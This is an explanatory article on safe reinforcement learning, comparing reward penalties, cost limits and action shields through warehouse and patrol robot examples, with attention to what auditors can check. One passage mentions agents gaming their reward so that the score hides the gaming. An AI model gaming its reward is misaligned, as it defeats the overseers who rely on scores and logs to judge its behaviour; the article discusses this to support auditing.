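# Constraining Actions or Changing Rewards in Safe Reinforcement Learning, and Which Is Easier to Audit

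## Three places to put a safety rule, and what an audit examines

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that lead to higher total scores. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare among the applications of reinforcement learning.

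Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which is a problem when the errors can hurt people. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives the example of robots that interact with humans and should never injure them while exploring. Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent such harm during training, after it, or both. Its methods differ in where the designer puts the safety rule, which determines what an outsider can later examine.

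### A warehouse robot as a decision process

A warehouse robot carries bins from the shelves to a packing station. People walk the same aisles, and the robot must not hit them. At each moment the robot is in some state, which consists of its position and speed, its sensor readings of people nearby, and whether it holds a bin. It then takes an action, such as driving on, turning or stopping. Its policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and is usually a neural network. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that the designer has defined. In this example, the reward is 10 for a delivered bin and 0 otherwise.

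The standard mathematical form for such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, defines it as a tuple of five objects:

(S, A, P, r, γ)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state and action are assumed to predict what comes next as well as the whole history would. This assumption fails if the designer leaves something out of the state. In Bista's example, a robot observes its current camera image but not its velocity, so different things can happen after two identical images. If the warehouse robot's state omits the direction in which people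 are walking, no safety rule defined over its states can distinguish someone approaching from someone leaving.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J_R(π), which is the average of G over all possible random outcomes. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each run is one delivery. A short route through a busy aisle delivers the bin at step 20, for a return of 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.18. A detour delivers it at step 40, for a return of about 6.69. The problem as defined so far doesn't account for people, so training will favour the busy aisle.

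### One rule, three places

The *Communications of the ACM* article lists three ways to add safety: engineer the reward, add a second function for cost, or block unsafe actions while the agent runs. The warehouse rule can be written in any of these ways. The reward and cost versions need a cost, a number that measures unsafe behaviour separately from the reward. Let c be 1 on a step in which the robot touches a person and 0 on every other step. Suppose also that the robot touches a person on one in every hundred trips through the busy aisle, ten steps into the trip, and never on the detour.

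A reward penalty puts the rule inside the reward. The agent trains on

r − λc

where λ, the penalty coefficient, is a fixed weight that sets how many points a contact takes away. With λ at 100, the busy aisle loses 100 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9 points on average. That leaves it at roughly 7.3, still ahead of the detour, and the robot keeps driving through the crowd. The order flips only when λ passes about 165. Bista warns of this case: an agent facing a collision penalty of −100 may still choose collision if it expects more reward elsewhere. The threshold also moves with things that have nothing to do with people. Double the reward for a bin and the coefficient has to pass about 330, although the aisle is exactly as dangerous as before. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) has a general result for a single decision. If the values of the available actions have known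 bounds, one can calculate a penalty large enough to ensure a permitted choice; if they can vary without bound, no fixed penalty will do.

Penalties are one form of reward modification. Another is reward shaping, which adds reward for behaviour that the designer thinks leads to good outcomes, such as a small bonus for keeping two metres away from people. Training with a penalty leaves a coefficient in the training code and a network whose weights reflect that coefficient in a way that nobody can work out by inspecting them.

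A cost limit keeps the two numbers apart. The designer states a maximum d for the accumulated cost, and the problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_C(π) is the expected sum of costs under the policy, and J_R(π) is the expected sum of rewards. Ray and colleagues proposed this as the main formalism for research on safe exploration. Part of the appeal is that the designer no longer has to decide how many bins an injury is worth. Packt's *OpenAI releases Safety Gym for prioritizing safety exploration in reinforcement learning* quotes OpenAI as saying, "We don't have to pick trade-offs—instead, we pick outcomes".

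The exchange rate is still there, but the algorithm finds it. In the most common method, training subtracts a weighted cost as before, and the weight is now a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

While the measured cost is above the limit, λ rises by an amount that depends on the step size η, and unsafe behaviour is penalised more heavily. When the cost drops below the limit, λ falls again. After training, only the limit d and the definition of the cost remain, both in the training configuration. The robot carries only the network, as it did with the penalty.

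An auditor who reads the limit also needs to know how the costs are added up. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the cost its own discount factor, and according to *ProSh* (2025), a paper on shielding, practitioners often set it higher than the one for reward. The reason is that discounting shrinks later costs. With a factor of 0.99, a contact at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a contact. Without discounting, a limit of 0.001 allows at most one contact per thousand trips on average.

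Such an average also bounds a probability. Every trip with a contact adds at least 1 to the count, so if the expected count is at most 0.001, the chance of any contact on a trip is at most 0.001. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same reasoning into the cost function. Over a run of T + 1 steps, it assigns 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is zero or less, the probability of ever being unsafe is at most δ. With discounting, the bound is only approximate, but the error shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The converse does not hold, because a policy can satisfy the probability bound and still exceed the limit on the average, for instance if its contacts are rare but come ten at a time.

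The remaining place for the rule is outside the policy. An action-space constraint assigns to each state s a set of permitted actions, A_safe(s), and the policy chooses from that set only:

π(s) ∈ A_safe(s)

With a person less than 1.5 metres ahead, the set of allowed actions might contain stopping and reversing but not driving on. A shield is an action-space constraint that engineers compute from a model of the environment and a safety specification. The specification states what must never happen, or may happen only with a stated probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to install a shield. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of the safe actions before it chooses. A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a pre-shield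 that wraps the environment and marks each action as allowed or not at every step.

This method produces a separate component that keeps running with the robot. Engineers can inspect, test or remove it without touching the network. It can also keep an intervention record, a log of each time it changed or blocked an action. This takes careful programming. Bista's sample code stores the policy's proposed action and the action that reached the environment in separate fields, because otherwise training would credit outcomes to actions the agent never took. The component is also limited by the accuracy of its model. It can keep the robot out of every state the model labels "collision", but it cannot make the vision system recognise a person crouching behind a pallet.

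### Two meanings of "constrained"

Researchers use "constrained policy" both for a policy trained under a cost limit and for one that may choose only actions in A_safe(s). In the warehouse, the two behave differently. With a limit of one contact per thousand trips, the best policy takes the busy aisle on one trip in ten, which reaches the limit exactly (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001) and earns more reward than always taking the detour. If an action-space constraint classes the turn into the busy aisle as unsafe, the robot takes the detour every time.

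*ProSh* contains a small decision problem of the same kind. The best policy under its expected-cost limit takes the risky action half the time, for a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5. A classic shield would block that action and so rule out this policy. *ProSh* treats this as a defect of classic shields, but whether it is one depends on what the cost represents. In the warehouse, the cost represents the robot hitting a person.

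Constraints also differ in when they must hold. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "constraint" both for limits on accumulated cost and for instantaneous constraints, which actions or states must satisfy at every step. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the accumulated cost must stay under its threshold in nearly every run, including training runs, and not just on average. Calling a policy "constrained" therefore doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the average run, each run or each step.

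An auditor needs different evidence for each of the two main senses. Checking a claim about a cost limit requires the value of d, the definition of c, and enough trials to estimate J_C(π). For an action-space constraint, the auditor examines the component and its specification, and also needs proof that the component was switched on when the robot moved.

### What an audit examines

An audit here means an examination of a system by someone who did not build it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper covers companies that develop the most capable AI systems, and it calls for third-party audits because developers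 have commercial reasons to assess themselves leniently. A firm that sells warehouse robots has the same reasons.

The auditor can examine the rule, the trained policy, or a log of the policy's behaviour, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. Auditing the rule means reading the coefficient, the limit or the safety specification to check whether it states the right thing. For instance, a cost function that registers only contacts with the front bumper misses a person struck by a bin that sticks out at the side. The auditor can find that fault without starting the robot, but cannot tell from the rule alone what the policy learned.

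Auditing the policy means running it, because an auditor can learn little from its weights. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, describes a saved network as an opaque function from observations to actions, and says a training log is evidence that a procedure ran but does not describe the behaviour it produced. Liu trained eight networks on each of two standard control tasks and extracted condition–action rules from their behaviour. The rule sets overlapped substantially, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. On fresh states, however, the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which Liu could not distinguish from chance. This is a single-author preprint on two small tasks, and its coarse division of states into bins may have affected the result. Even so, in this case a readable summary of several policies gave almost no indication of whether they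 would act alike.

A log shows what the robot did in the situations it met. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the later training of AI models, recommends storing every run in full, with each component of the reward listed separately. It argues that a reward score goes up when an agent games it, so the score cannot reveal the gaming, whereas people can go back to stored runs with new questions about what the agent did. Liu cautions that replaying the recorded steps can confirm that a log is consistent with the environment, but not that whoever made the recording was honest.

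Four questions make it possible to compare the methods from an auditor's side.

1. Is the requirement written down, with a level? "At most one contact per thousand trips" has a level, and "drives safely around people" has none. There are awkward cases: in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) the agent has to learn both the cost function and the threshold, so the level exists only as a product of training.
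2. Can an auditor check compliance? By ordinary statistics, about 3,000 independent test trips without a contact support the claim of at most one trip with a contact in a thousand at 95% confidence, provided the test aisles resemble the real ones.
3. Does operation leave a record? An example would be an entry stating that at 14:02 the policy chose to drive on and the shield stopped the robot.
4. Is a relaxation visible? Suppose a site manager cuts the minimum distance from 1.5 metres to 1 metre before a busy weekend: the auditor would need to find the old value, the new one and the date. Some relaxations happen without a manager. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields that adapt their own risk threshold and gradually loosen it as the agent becomes more proficient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they rest on and lapse when those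 no longer hold, which is only workable if someone can see the change.

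## How surveys of safe reinforcement learning divide the field

The split between reward, cost and blocked actions is one way to sort the field. Other surveys sort methods by what changes during learning, how often a limit must hold, or how strong the guarantee is. Auditors need to know these schemes because the meaning of words like "constraint" and "guarantee" depends on the scheme, and a developer making a safety claim may not say which one they are using.

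### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides methods into two branches. The first changes the optimality criterion, which is the quantity that training maximises. The second keeps that criterion and changes exploration, which is how the agent tries out actions while it learns. The branches overlap because an agent trained on a different criterion also explores differently.

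Changes to the criterion fall into four groups. The worst-case criterion ranks policies by their worst outcome. García and Fernández reprint an example in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another has 310 for both (leaving out a small term common to all four figures). The first policy is better by one point under ordinary training, which maximises expected return, but the second is better under the worst-case criterion. The risk-sensitive criterion combines return and risk into one score, with a parameter for how much the risk counts. The constrained criterion maximises return while keeping some other expected quantity within a bound. The fourth group consists of measures from finance, such as value-at-risk.

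Cost limits belong under the constrained criterion, but penalties are harder to classify. A method that subtracts a weighted measure of risk, such as the probability of entering an error state, is risk-sensitive. A designer who only writes −100 for a crash into the reward function hasn't changed the criterion, because the agent still maximises expected return. The survey mentions a 2009 helicopter-control competition in which crashes carried large negative rewards, so the winner also had to avoid crashing.

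The 2015 scheme has no category for action filters. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the first work on shielded reinforcement learning appeared in 2018. The closest category is teacher advice, an exploration method in which a human or a simple controller supplies actions to the learner. It matches only loosely, because the teacher shares the agent's goal of maximising return and helps while it learns, whereas a shield enforces a separate specification and can stay in place after training.

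### Totals, single steps and strength of guarantee

*Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) divides constraints into cumulative ones, such as a limit on the energy a robot uses, and instantaneous ones, such as a rule that a car must never cause an accident.

They then split instantaneous constraints into explicit and implicit ones, which is probably the more useful distinction for an auditor. An explicit constraint, such as a storage capacity, has a formula that anyone can evaluate for a given action. An implicit constraint has no exact formula because the system is too complex, so engineers have to model or learn it. In the warehouse, a cap on the commanded speed is explicit, and an auditor can check it for every line of a log. A requirement that a turn not lead to a contact is implicit, so the auditor has to examine the model that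 predicts contacts.

Gu and colleagues published a broader review, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in an IEEE journal in 2024. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an extensive review of methods, theory and applications.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) classify methods by the strength of their safety guarantees, which they call the common classification. Methods with soft constraints let the agent try any action and learn about safety from experience. They usually produce a safer policy, but without a formal guarantee. Methods with probabilistic guarantees use a probabilistic model to restrict actions, and sometimes fail to block an unsafe one. Methods with hard guarantees let the agent execute only verified actions, both during and after training.

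At each step, a safety function checks an action by calculating a set that contains every state the action could lead to. It approves the action only if all those states are safe and each leaves at least one approved action for the next step. A system that starts in an approved state can therefore always stay safe until the end of the run. The function may reject safe actions, but it never approves an unsafe one, provided that the model covers all the safety-relevant behavior of the real system. Engineers can't use the method without such a model. Krasowski and colleagues say the main advantage of soft constraints is that they need no model, and consider them suited to settings where unsafe actions cause no major damage. Their contribution is to divide the hard methods by what happens to an unsafe action (replacement, projection or masking) and to compare the three on a pendulum and a quadrotor.

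Reward penalties and cost limits both count as soft in this classification, but only a cost limit gives an auditor a level to test against. A method can do well on strength of guarantee and badly on ease of checking, or the reverse.

### Seven ways to write a constraint

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui object that other surveys, including those by Liu, Halev and Liu and by Gu and colleagues, concentrate on methods. They instead sort constrained methods by the mathematical form of the constraint. In the formulas below, c_t is the cost at step t, d is a limit, γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and a run goes from step 0 to step T. E is an average over the runs that a policy produces, and P is a probability over those runs.

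The most popular form limits the expected cumulative cost, as in the CMDP of the previous section:

E[ c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + … ] ≤ d

A variant, the "state constraint", limits the expected (discounted) number of visits to a set of unsafe states. It is the same formulation with a cost of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. The name could mislead an auditor into thinking that these visits are forbidden.

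A joint chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during the run:

P[ s_t is unsafe at some step t ] ≤ δ

A limit at every step can hold on average or in every run:

E[ c_t ] ≤ d_t for every t

P[ c_t ≤ d_t ] = 1 for every t

The limit d_t may change over time, as a speed limit changes along a road. Wachi, Shen and Sui list the version with one fixed limit as a separate formulation. The last of the seven limits the total in every run, not just on average:

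P[ c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + … ≤ d ] = 1

A run can meet a limit on total cost while breaking a limit on the cost of any single step, or the reverse. Suppose the warehouse robot's cost at each step rises from 0, when nobody is within two metres, to 1 at contact. The limits are 0.8 on the undiscounted total and 0.3 on any single step. In run A, the robot follows someone a little too closely for five steps, at a cost of 0.2 each. No step exceeds 0.3, but the total is 1.0, so run A meets the step limit and breaks the limit on the total. In run B, the robot passes close to someone once, at a cost of 0.6, and the cost is 0 at every other step. Run B meets the limit on the total and breaks the step limit.

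The other formulations apply to policies rather than single runs, because they limit an average or a probability. Suppose a policy produces run A on half of its trips and a run without any cost on the other half. Its average total is 0.5, which satisfies the expected-cost limit of 0.8, even though half of its trips exceed that limit. If a state is unsafe when its cost is above 0.5, this policy never enters an unsafe state, so it also satisfies any chance constraint. A policy that produces run B on every trip has an average total of 0.6, which satisfies the expected-cost limit, but it enters an unsafe state on every trip.

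### Which constraints convert into which

If every run stays within a limit on the total, the average run does too, and the same is true of limits on a single step. The reverse isn't true, because the policy that alternates between run A and a clean run stays within the limit on average even though run A exceeds it. A step limit also doesn't guarantee a tight limit on the total. For example, a limit of 0.3 per step over five steps guarantees only that the total is at most 1.5.

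Wachi, Shen and Sui prove less obvious conversions with the help of a running budget. The budget b starts at d and shrinks with each cost:

b₀ = d

b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t) / γ_c

Limiting the total cost of every run is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to the budget that remains. In run A, the remaining budget before each of the first five steps is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the fifth step exceeds it with a cost of 0.2. This form is convenient for an audit because a log of the budget shows the step at which the robot exceeded it.

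They apply the same argument to averages and conclude that an expected-cost limit converts into a limit on the expected cost at every step. However, the step limits in the proof are expected remaining budgets, which depend on the policy, so they can't be set as fixed numbers before training. Suppose each run has two steps and the limit is one contact in total. A policy that makes contact only at the first step complies, as does one that makes contact only at the second. Fixed step limits that allow both policies would have to allow one contact at each step, which would also allow a policy that makes contact twice.

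As the previous section showed, a limit on the expected number of violations also bounds the probability of any violation, which is what a chance constraint limits, but the reverse does not hold. Wachi, Shen and Sui call this a conservative approximation, and add that chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. A developer may therefore state a probability in the safety claim after training with a limit on the expected count. That is acceptable if the auditor can see both numbers and the training did not discount violations.

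The form of the constraint also determines what an auditor can prove from a log. One logged violation refutes a claim that the constraint holds in every run, but it is little evidence against a claim about an average or a probability, which only a large sample can test. No number of clean runs proves that a violation has probability zero, so that claim has to rest on a proof about a model, and the auditor has to check the model.

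Safety guarantees also differ greatly between formulations. Of the 18 algorithms that Wachi, Shen and Sui list for constraints on expected cumulative cost with live interaction, 12 have no safety guarantee and only one has a guarantee that covers training. Of the eight they list for a fixed limit that must hold at every step with probability 1, seven have a guarantee both during and after training. Wachi, Shen and Sui note that the stricter formulations usually yield somewhat less reward, and that widely used open-source libraries mostly implement the two formulations that limit a total.

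Even "no guarantee" depends on who is counting. Constrained policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm for cost limits, has none in that table, but Kushwaha and colleagues credit it with a guarantee of near-satisfaction at every update. They give the bound:

cost after the update ≤ d + √(2κ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here κ limits how far one update may change the policy, and ε measures the largest expected change in cost from the new policy's choice of action in any state. With κ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 14. If each contact costs 1, that guarantee would not reassure warehouse workers. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but only test runs can show whether it does.

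### Shaping, constraining and shielding

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the three approaches of the previous section shaping, constraining and shielding. Kushwaha and colleagues divide methods into four groups: constrained optimisation, safety shields, risk-sensitive methods, and extensions to several agents. They treat a fixed penalty as one way of handling several objectives at once, and add risk measures to the list of constraints. One such measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which lets a designer limit rare disasters that an ordinary average would hide.

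| Survey | Reward penalty or shaping | Cost limit | Action-space constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| García and Fernández | Risk-sensitive criterion, if the penalty measures risk | Constrained criterion | No entry; teacher advice is nearest |
| Liu, Halev and Liu | A means of solving cumulative constraints | Cumulative constraint | A means of enforcing instantaneous constraints |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Soft | Soft | Probabilistic or hard, depending on the model |
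| Wachi, Shen and Sui | Outside the seven formulations | Limit on a total, on average or in every run | Limit at every step; formal specifications stay outside |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | Weighted sum of objectives | Constrained optimisation | Safety shields and action correction |
| *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Shaping | Constraining | Shielding |

Some systems fit in two columns, such as a shield that also subtracts reward for risky actions. The terminology is also ambiguous. Kushwaha and colleagues report that people often call the Lagrange-multiplier method "reward shaping", so a developer who uses that phrase may mean either a bonus for keeping two metres away or a numerical cost limit. Only the cost limit gives an auditor a level to check.

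Surveys can also describe the same method quite differently. In 2018 Dalal and colleagues introduced a safety layer, which makes the smallest change to the agent's chosen action that keeps the predicted next state within bounds. Liu, Halev and Liu cite it in their account of implicit constraints. Krasowski and colleagues list it under probabilistic guarantees, while Wachi, Shen and Sui list it under limits that hold at every step with probability 1. Kushwaha and colleagues state that the layer rules out immediate violations if a linear approximation of the system's behaviour is accurate, which reconciles these descriptions. An auditor who hears "zero violations" should therefore ask for the approximation and evidence of its accuracy before considering how the method is classified.

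A probabilistic shield can let an agent exceed the risk limit it is meant to enforce, which none of the category names reveals. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must be at most 0.1. A policy meets this specification if it takes the riskier action B at most once and otherwise takes the cautious action A. The kind of shield that the article favours allows any action after which the agent could still keep to the limit by acting cautiously from then on. Because this shield checks each step separately, the agent may take B every time and break the specification. If each B carried a risk of 8%, for instance, the risk over four steps would be about 28%. A shield could instead count risks already taken, but the article describes this as conservative and hard to compute. A threshold of 0.1 in a shield's configuration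 therefore limits each decision, and an auditor still has to find out the risk of a whole run.

### What the surveys say about auditing

Wachi, Shen and Sui report no direct measurement of auditability, and neither do Kushwaha and colleagues or *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Such a measurement could test, for example, whether inspectors find a planted fault more often in a shield than in a reward function. Liu, Halev and Liu score methods only on performance, scalability, computational complexity and theoretical support. A comparison of how easy the approaches are to audit therefore has to rest on arguments and indirect evidence.

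The main argument in the surveys is about separating safety from the objective. Kushwaha and colleagues write that a constrained formulation "cleanly separates objectives and safety". *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that a shield's specification is independent of what the agent is trying to learn. This separation supports a yes to the first audit question, whether the requirement is written down with a level. It gives weaker support for a yes to the second, whether an auditor can check compliance, because a policy can still violate a clearly written limit.

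Kushwaha and colleagues discuss how to assign blame when several agents share a safety constraint, and they regard a general solution as an open problem. If two warehouse robots block an aisle and a third swerves into a person, the total cost doesn't show which robot caused the contact. One idea is to hold each robot responsible for how much its own actions raised the overall risk.

Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers seeking hard guarantees often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable violation caused by someone else does not count against the agent. A robot with a proof of passive safety may still be involved in collisions, and a report of zero violations may leave them out, so an auditor needs the definition of a violation as well as the count.

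Explanation gets less attention. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ends with a list of challenges, including whether people can explain shields in ways that increase trust. An inspector can examine a shield in principle, but cannot read through a table of permitted actions for millions of states.

Kushwaha and colleagues suggest using a shield early in training and gradually removing it as the agent's own policy becomes safe under learned constraints. This may well produce a good policy, but it would make an auditor's work harder. If the shield is gone by the time the robot reaches a customer, the robot no longer has the component that would have recorded interventions.

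## A patrol robot whose task no fixed reward weights can express

A developer who wants a robot to respect a limit can let training adjust a Lagrange multiplier or set a fixed penalty coefficient by hand. The two methods can produce different policies, so an auditor can't treat the choice as an engineering detail. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol task, small enough to solve by hand, in which no fixed coefficients make a policy that does the job score higher than every policy that doesn't.

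### The task and a policy that meets it

The robot moves among three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2. In R1 or R2 it can stay or return to R0, so every trip between R1 and R2 passes through R0. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2. While meeting these requirements, it should spend as much time as possible in R0. These shares of time are long-run averages without discounting.

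The two requirements take up two thirds of the time, so the robot can spend at most a third of it in R0. It reaches that maximum if it always chooses each of its two allowed moves with probability 1/2. To check this, write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the long-run shares. Whenever the robot is in R1, it has either just come from R0 or stayed where it was, so

p₁ = ½p₀ + ½p₁

which gives p₁ = p₀. The same sum for R2 gives p₂ = p₀, so each share is 1/3.

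The robot needs either randomness or memory to visit both regions. If it always makes the same move from the same place, it always takes the same exit from R0 and never reaches the other region. A robot that remembers where it went last can repeat the loop R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, which also gives each place a third of the time.

### Weights below, at and above 1

The usual way to hand such a problem to a learning algorithm is to fold the requirements into a single score, the Lagrangian:

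L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + λ₁(V₁(π) − 1/3) + λ₂(V₂(π) − 1/3)

V₀, V₁ and V₂ are the shares of time that policy π spends in R0, R1 and R2. For fixed λ₁ and λ₂, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns a reward of 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. The subtracted thirds are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is best. The weights here reward compliance, whereas the warehouse coefficient penalised harm, but the form is the same.

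With λ₁ and λ₂ equal, three policies earn the following average reward per step (again without the subtracted thirds).

| Policy | Weights of 0.9 | Weights of 1 | Weights of 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternate between R0 and R1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Choose each allowed move with probability 1/2 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Stay in R1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |

Below 1, R0 pays best, so the robot goes there every other step. That leaves half its time for two regions that need two thirds between them. Above 1, R0 pays worst, so the robot settles in one region for good and never patrols the other. (A robot that picked its region by coin toss would average half its time in each over many runs. It would pass a test on averages while neglecting one region in every single run.)

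When both weights are exactly 1, every step earns the same reward wherever the robot is, so every policy is optimal. That includes the compliant policy, but also staying in R1 forever, and training doesn't favor one over the other. Unequal weights don't help either. If λ₁ is larger than λ₂, a step in R1 always earns more than a step in R2, so the best policy avoids R2.

The patrol task is consistent with *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which proves that with the right multipliers, the highest attainable value of L equals the best reward available under the constraints. Once the thirds are subtracted, the highest value of L is 0.35 for weights of 0.9, 0.333 for weights of 1, and 0.367 for weights of 1.1. The lowest of these, one third, is the largest share of time in R0 that the requirements permit. So the weights of 1 give the *value* of the best compliant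 policy, but they don't show how to find that policy. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that fixing the multiplier at its optimal value turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that the example is not contrived. An ordinary decision process always has a best policy without randomness, but a constrained one often needs randomness. Whenever it does, several policies must tie at the optimal multiplier. For example, the warehouse robot's best policy under the cost limit mixes the two routes, and every mixture ties at the threshold coefficient.

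### The multiplier update, and why the policy keeps switching

The multiplier update from the warehouse applies here with its sign reversed, because the requirement sets a minimum and not a maximum. The algorithm divides time into epochs and adjusts each weight after every epoch:

λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ − η(share of the epoch in R1 − 1/3))

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use a step size η of 0.5 and epochs of 10 steps. Suppose λ₁ is 0.90 and the robot has spent the whole epoch going back and forth between R0 and R2. Its share in R1 is 0, so λ₁ rises to 0.90 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 1.07. Now R1 pays best, and the best policy is to stay there. Carrying the sums forward, and ignoring the odd step spent travelling, gives this sequence:

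| Epoch | λ₁ | λ₂ | Best policy for these weights | Share in R1 | Share in R2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Alternate between R0 and R2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.87 | Stay in R1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.03 | Stay in R2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Alternate between R0 and R1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Over the four epochs the robot spends 37.5% of its time in each region, which satisfies both requirements, although each epoch on its own breaks at least one of them. The switching continues because the best policy for any set of weights neglects some region, which raises that region's weight until the policy changes. In a run of 1,000 epochs by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the probability of staying in R1 kept jumping between 0 and 1, including at epoch 989, just as λ₁ passed 1.

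The long-run average meets its target because each epoch adds η times its shortfall to the multiplier λ₁, so λ₁ stays small only if the shortfalls nearly cancel out. With η = 0.5, if λ₁ starts at 0 and is near 1 after 1,000 epochs, the average shortfall is at most about 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2 percentage points.

When the developer stops training, the network they save holds whichever of the switching policies was current. A training log could show near-perfect average compliance while the saved network never enters R2. Ding and colleagues make the same complaint about convergence proofs that cover only averages, since an average can hide large swings from one policy to the next. The switches also come late in practice. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes multiplier methods as too lenient while the multiplier is small and too cautious once it has grown. When Calvo-Fullana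 and colleagues let the network and the multiplier learn at the same time, λ₁ passed 1 around epoch 382,000, and the policy switched about 8,000 epochs later.

### Keeping the multiplier running during operation

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of the solution. They add the multipliers to the state, so the network receives both the robot's position and the current weights. During training, they sample many combinations of weights, and the network learns the best policy for each through any standard algorithm. The multipliers are updated only after training, while the robot operates. They start at zero, and their values determine which learned policy the robot follows in the next epoch.

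The resulting behaviour provably meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, under four assumptions. Some policy must meet all the requirements by some margin, rewards must be bounded, training must have found the best policy for each set of weights, and the shares measured in an epoch must be unbiased estimates of the policy's long-run shares. (A variant in the paper's appendix replaces this last assumption with a suitable choice of epoch length.) The method loses at most ηB²/2 in the main reward, where B is the largest possible gap between a single step's reward and its requirement. In the patrol task B is 2/3, so with η at 0.5 the robot's share of time in R0 could fall short of the ideal third by as much as 0.11. A smaller η reduces this possible shortfall but makes the robot slower to react when it has neglected a region.

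In a larger test, a simulated agent in a square area had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The test was fairly easy, because the requirements add up to only half the agent's time and nothing else competed for the other half. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to teams whose members must agree on the multipliers by exchanging messages. Their constraint violation shrinks with more rounds of exchange and a better-connected network.

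This kind of robot has advantages for an auditor. The software that runs on the robot contains the requirement as a number, one third, and anyone with a long enough log can compare that number with the share of time the robot spends in each region. The multiplier is also a useful record. If λ₁ started at 0 and never hit its floor, it equals η/10 times the number of steps by which the robot is behind schedule in R1. A reading of 1.07 therefore means that the robot is about 21 steps behind schedule there.

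The auditor would worry that the guarantee holds only over the long run. If an epoch lasts a night, the robot may leave R2 unvisited all night and still be on course to meet the requirement. A site that needs cover every night has to write that into the requirement. The auditor would also worry that the required level affects operation only through the update rule. A site manager could lower it from a third to a quarter without retraining anything, and the change would be visible only if the robot logs its own settings.

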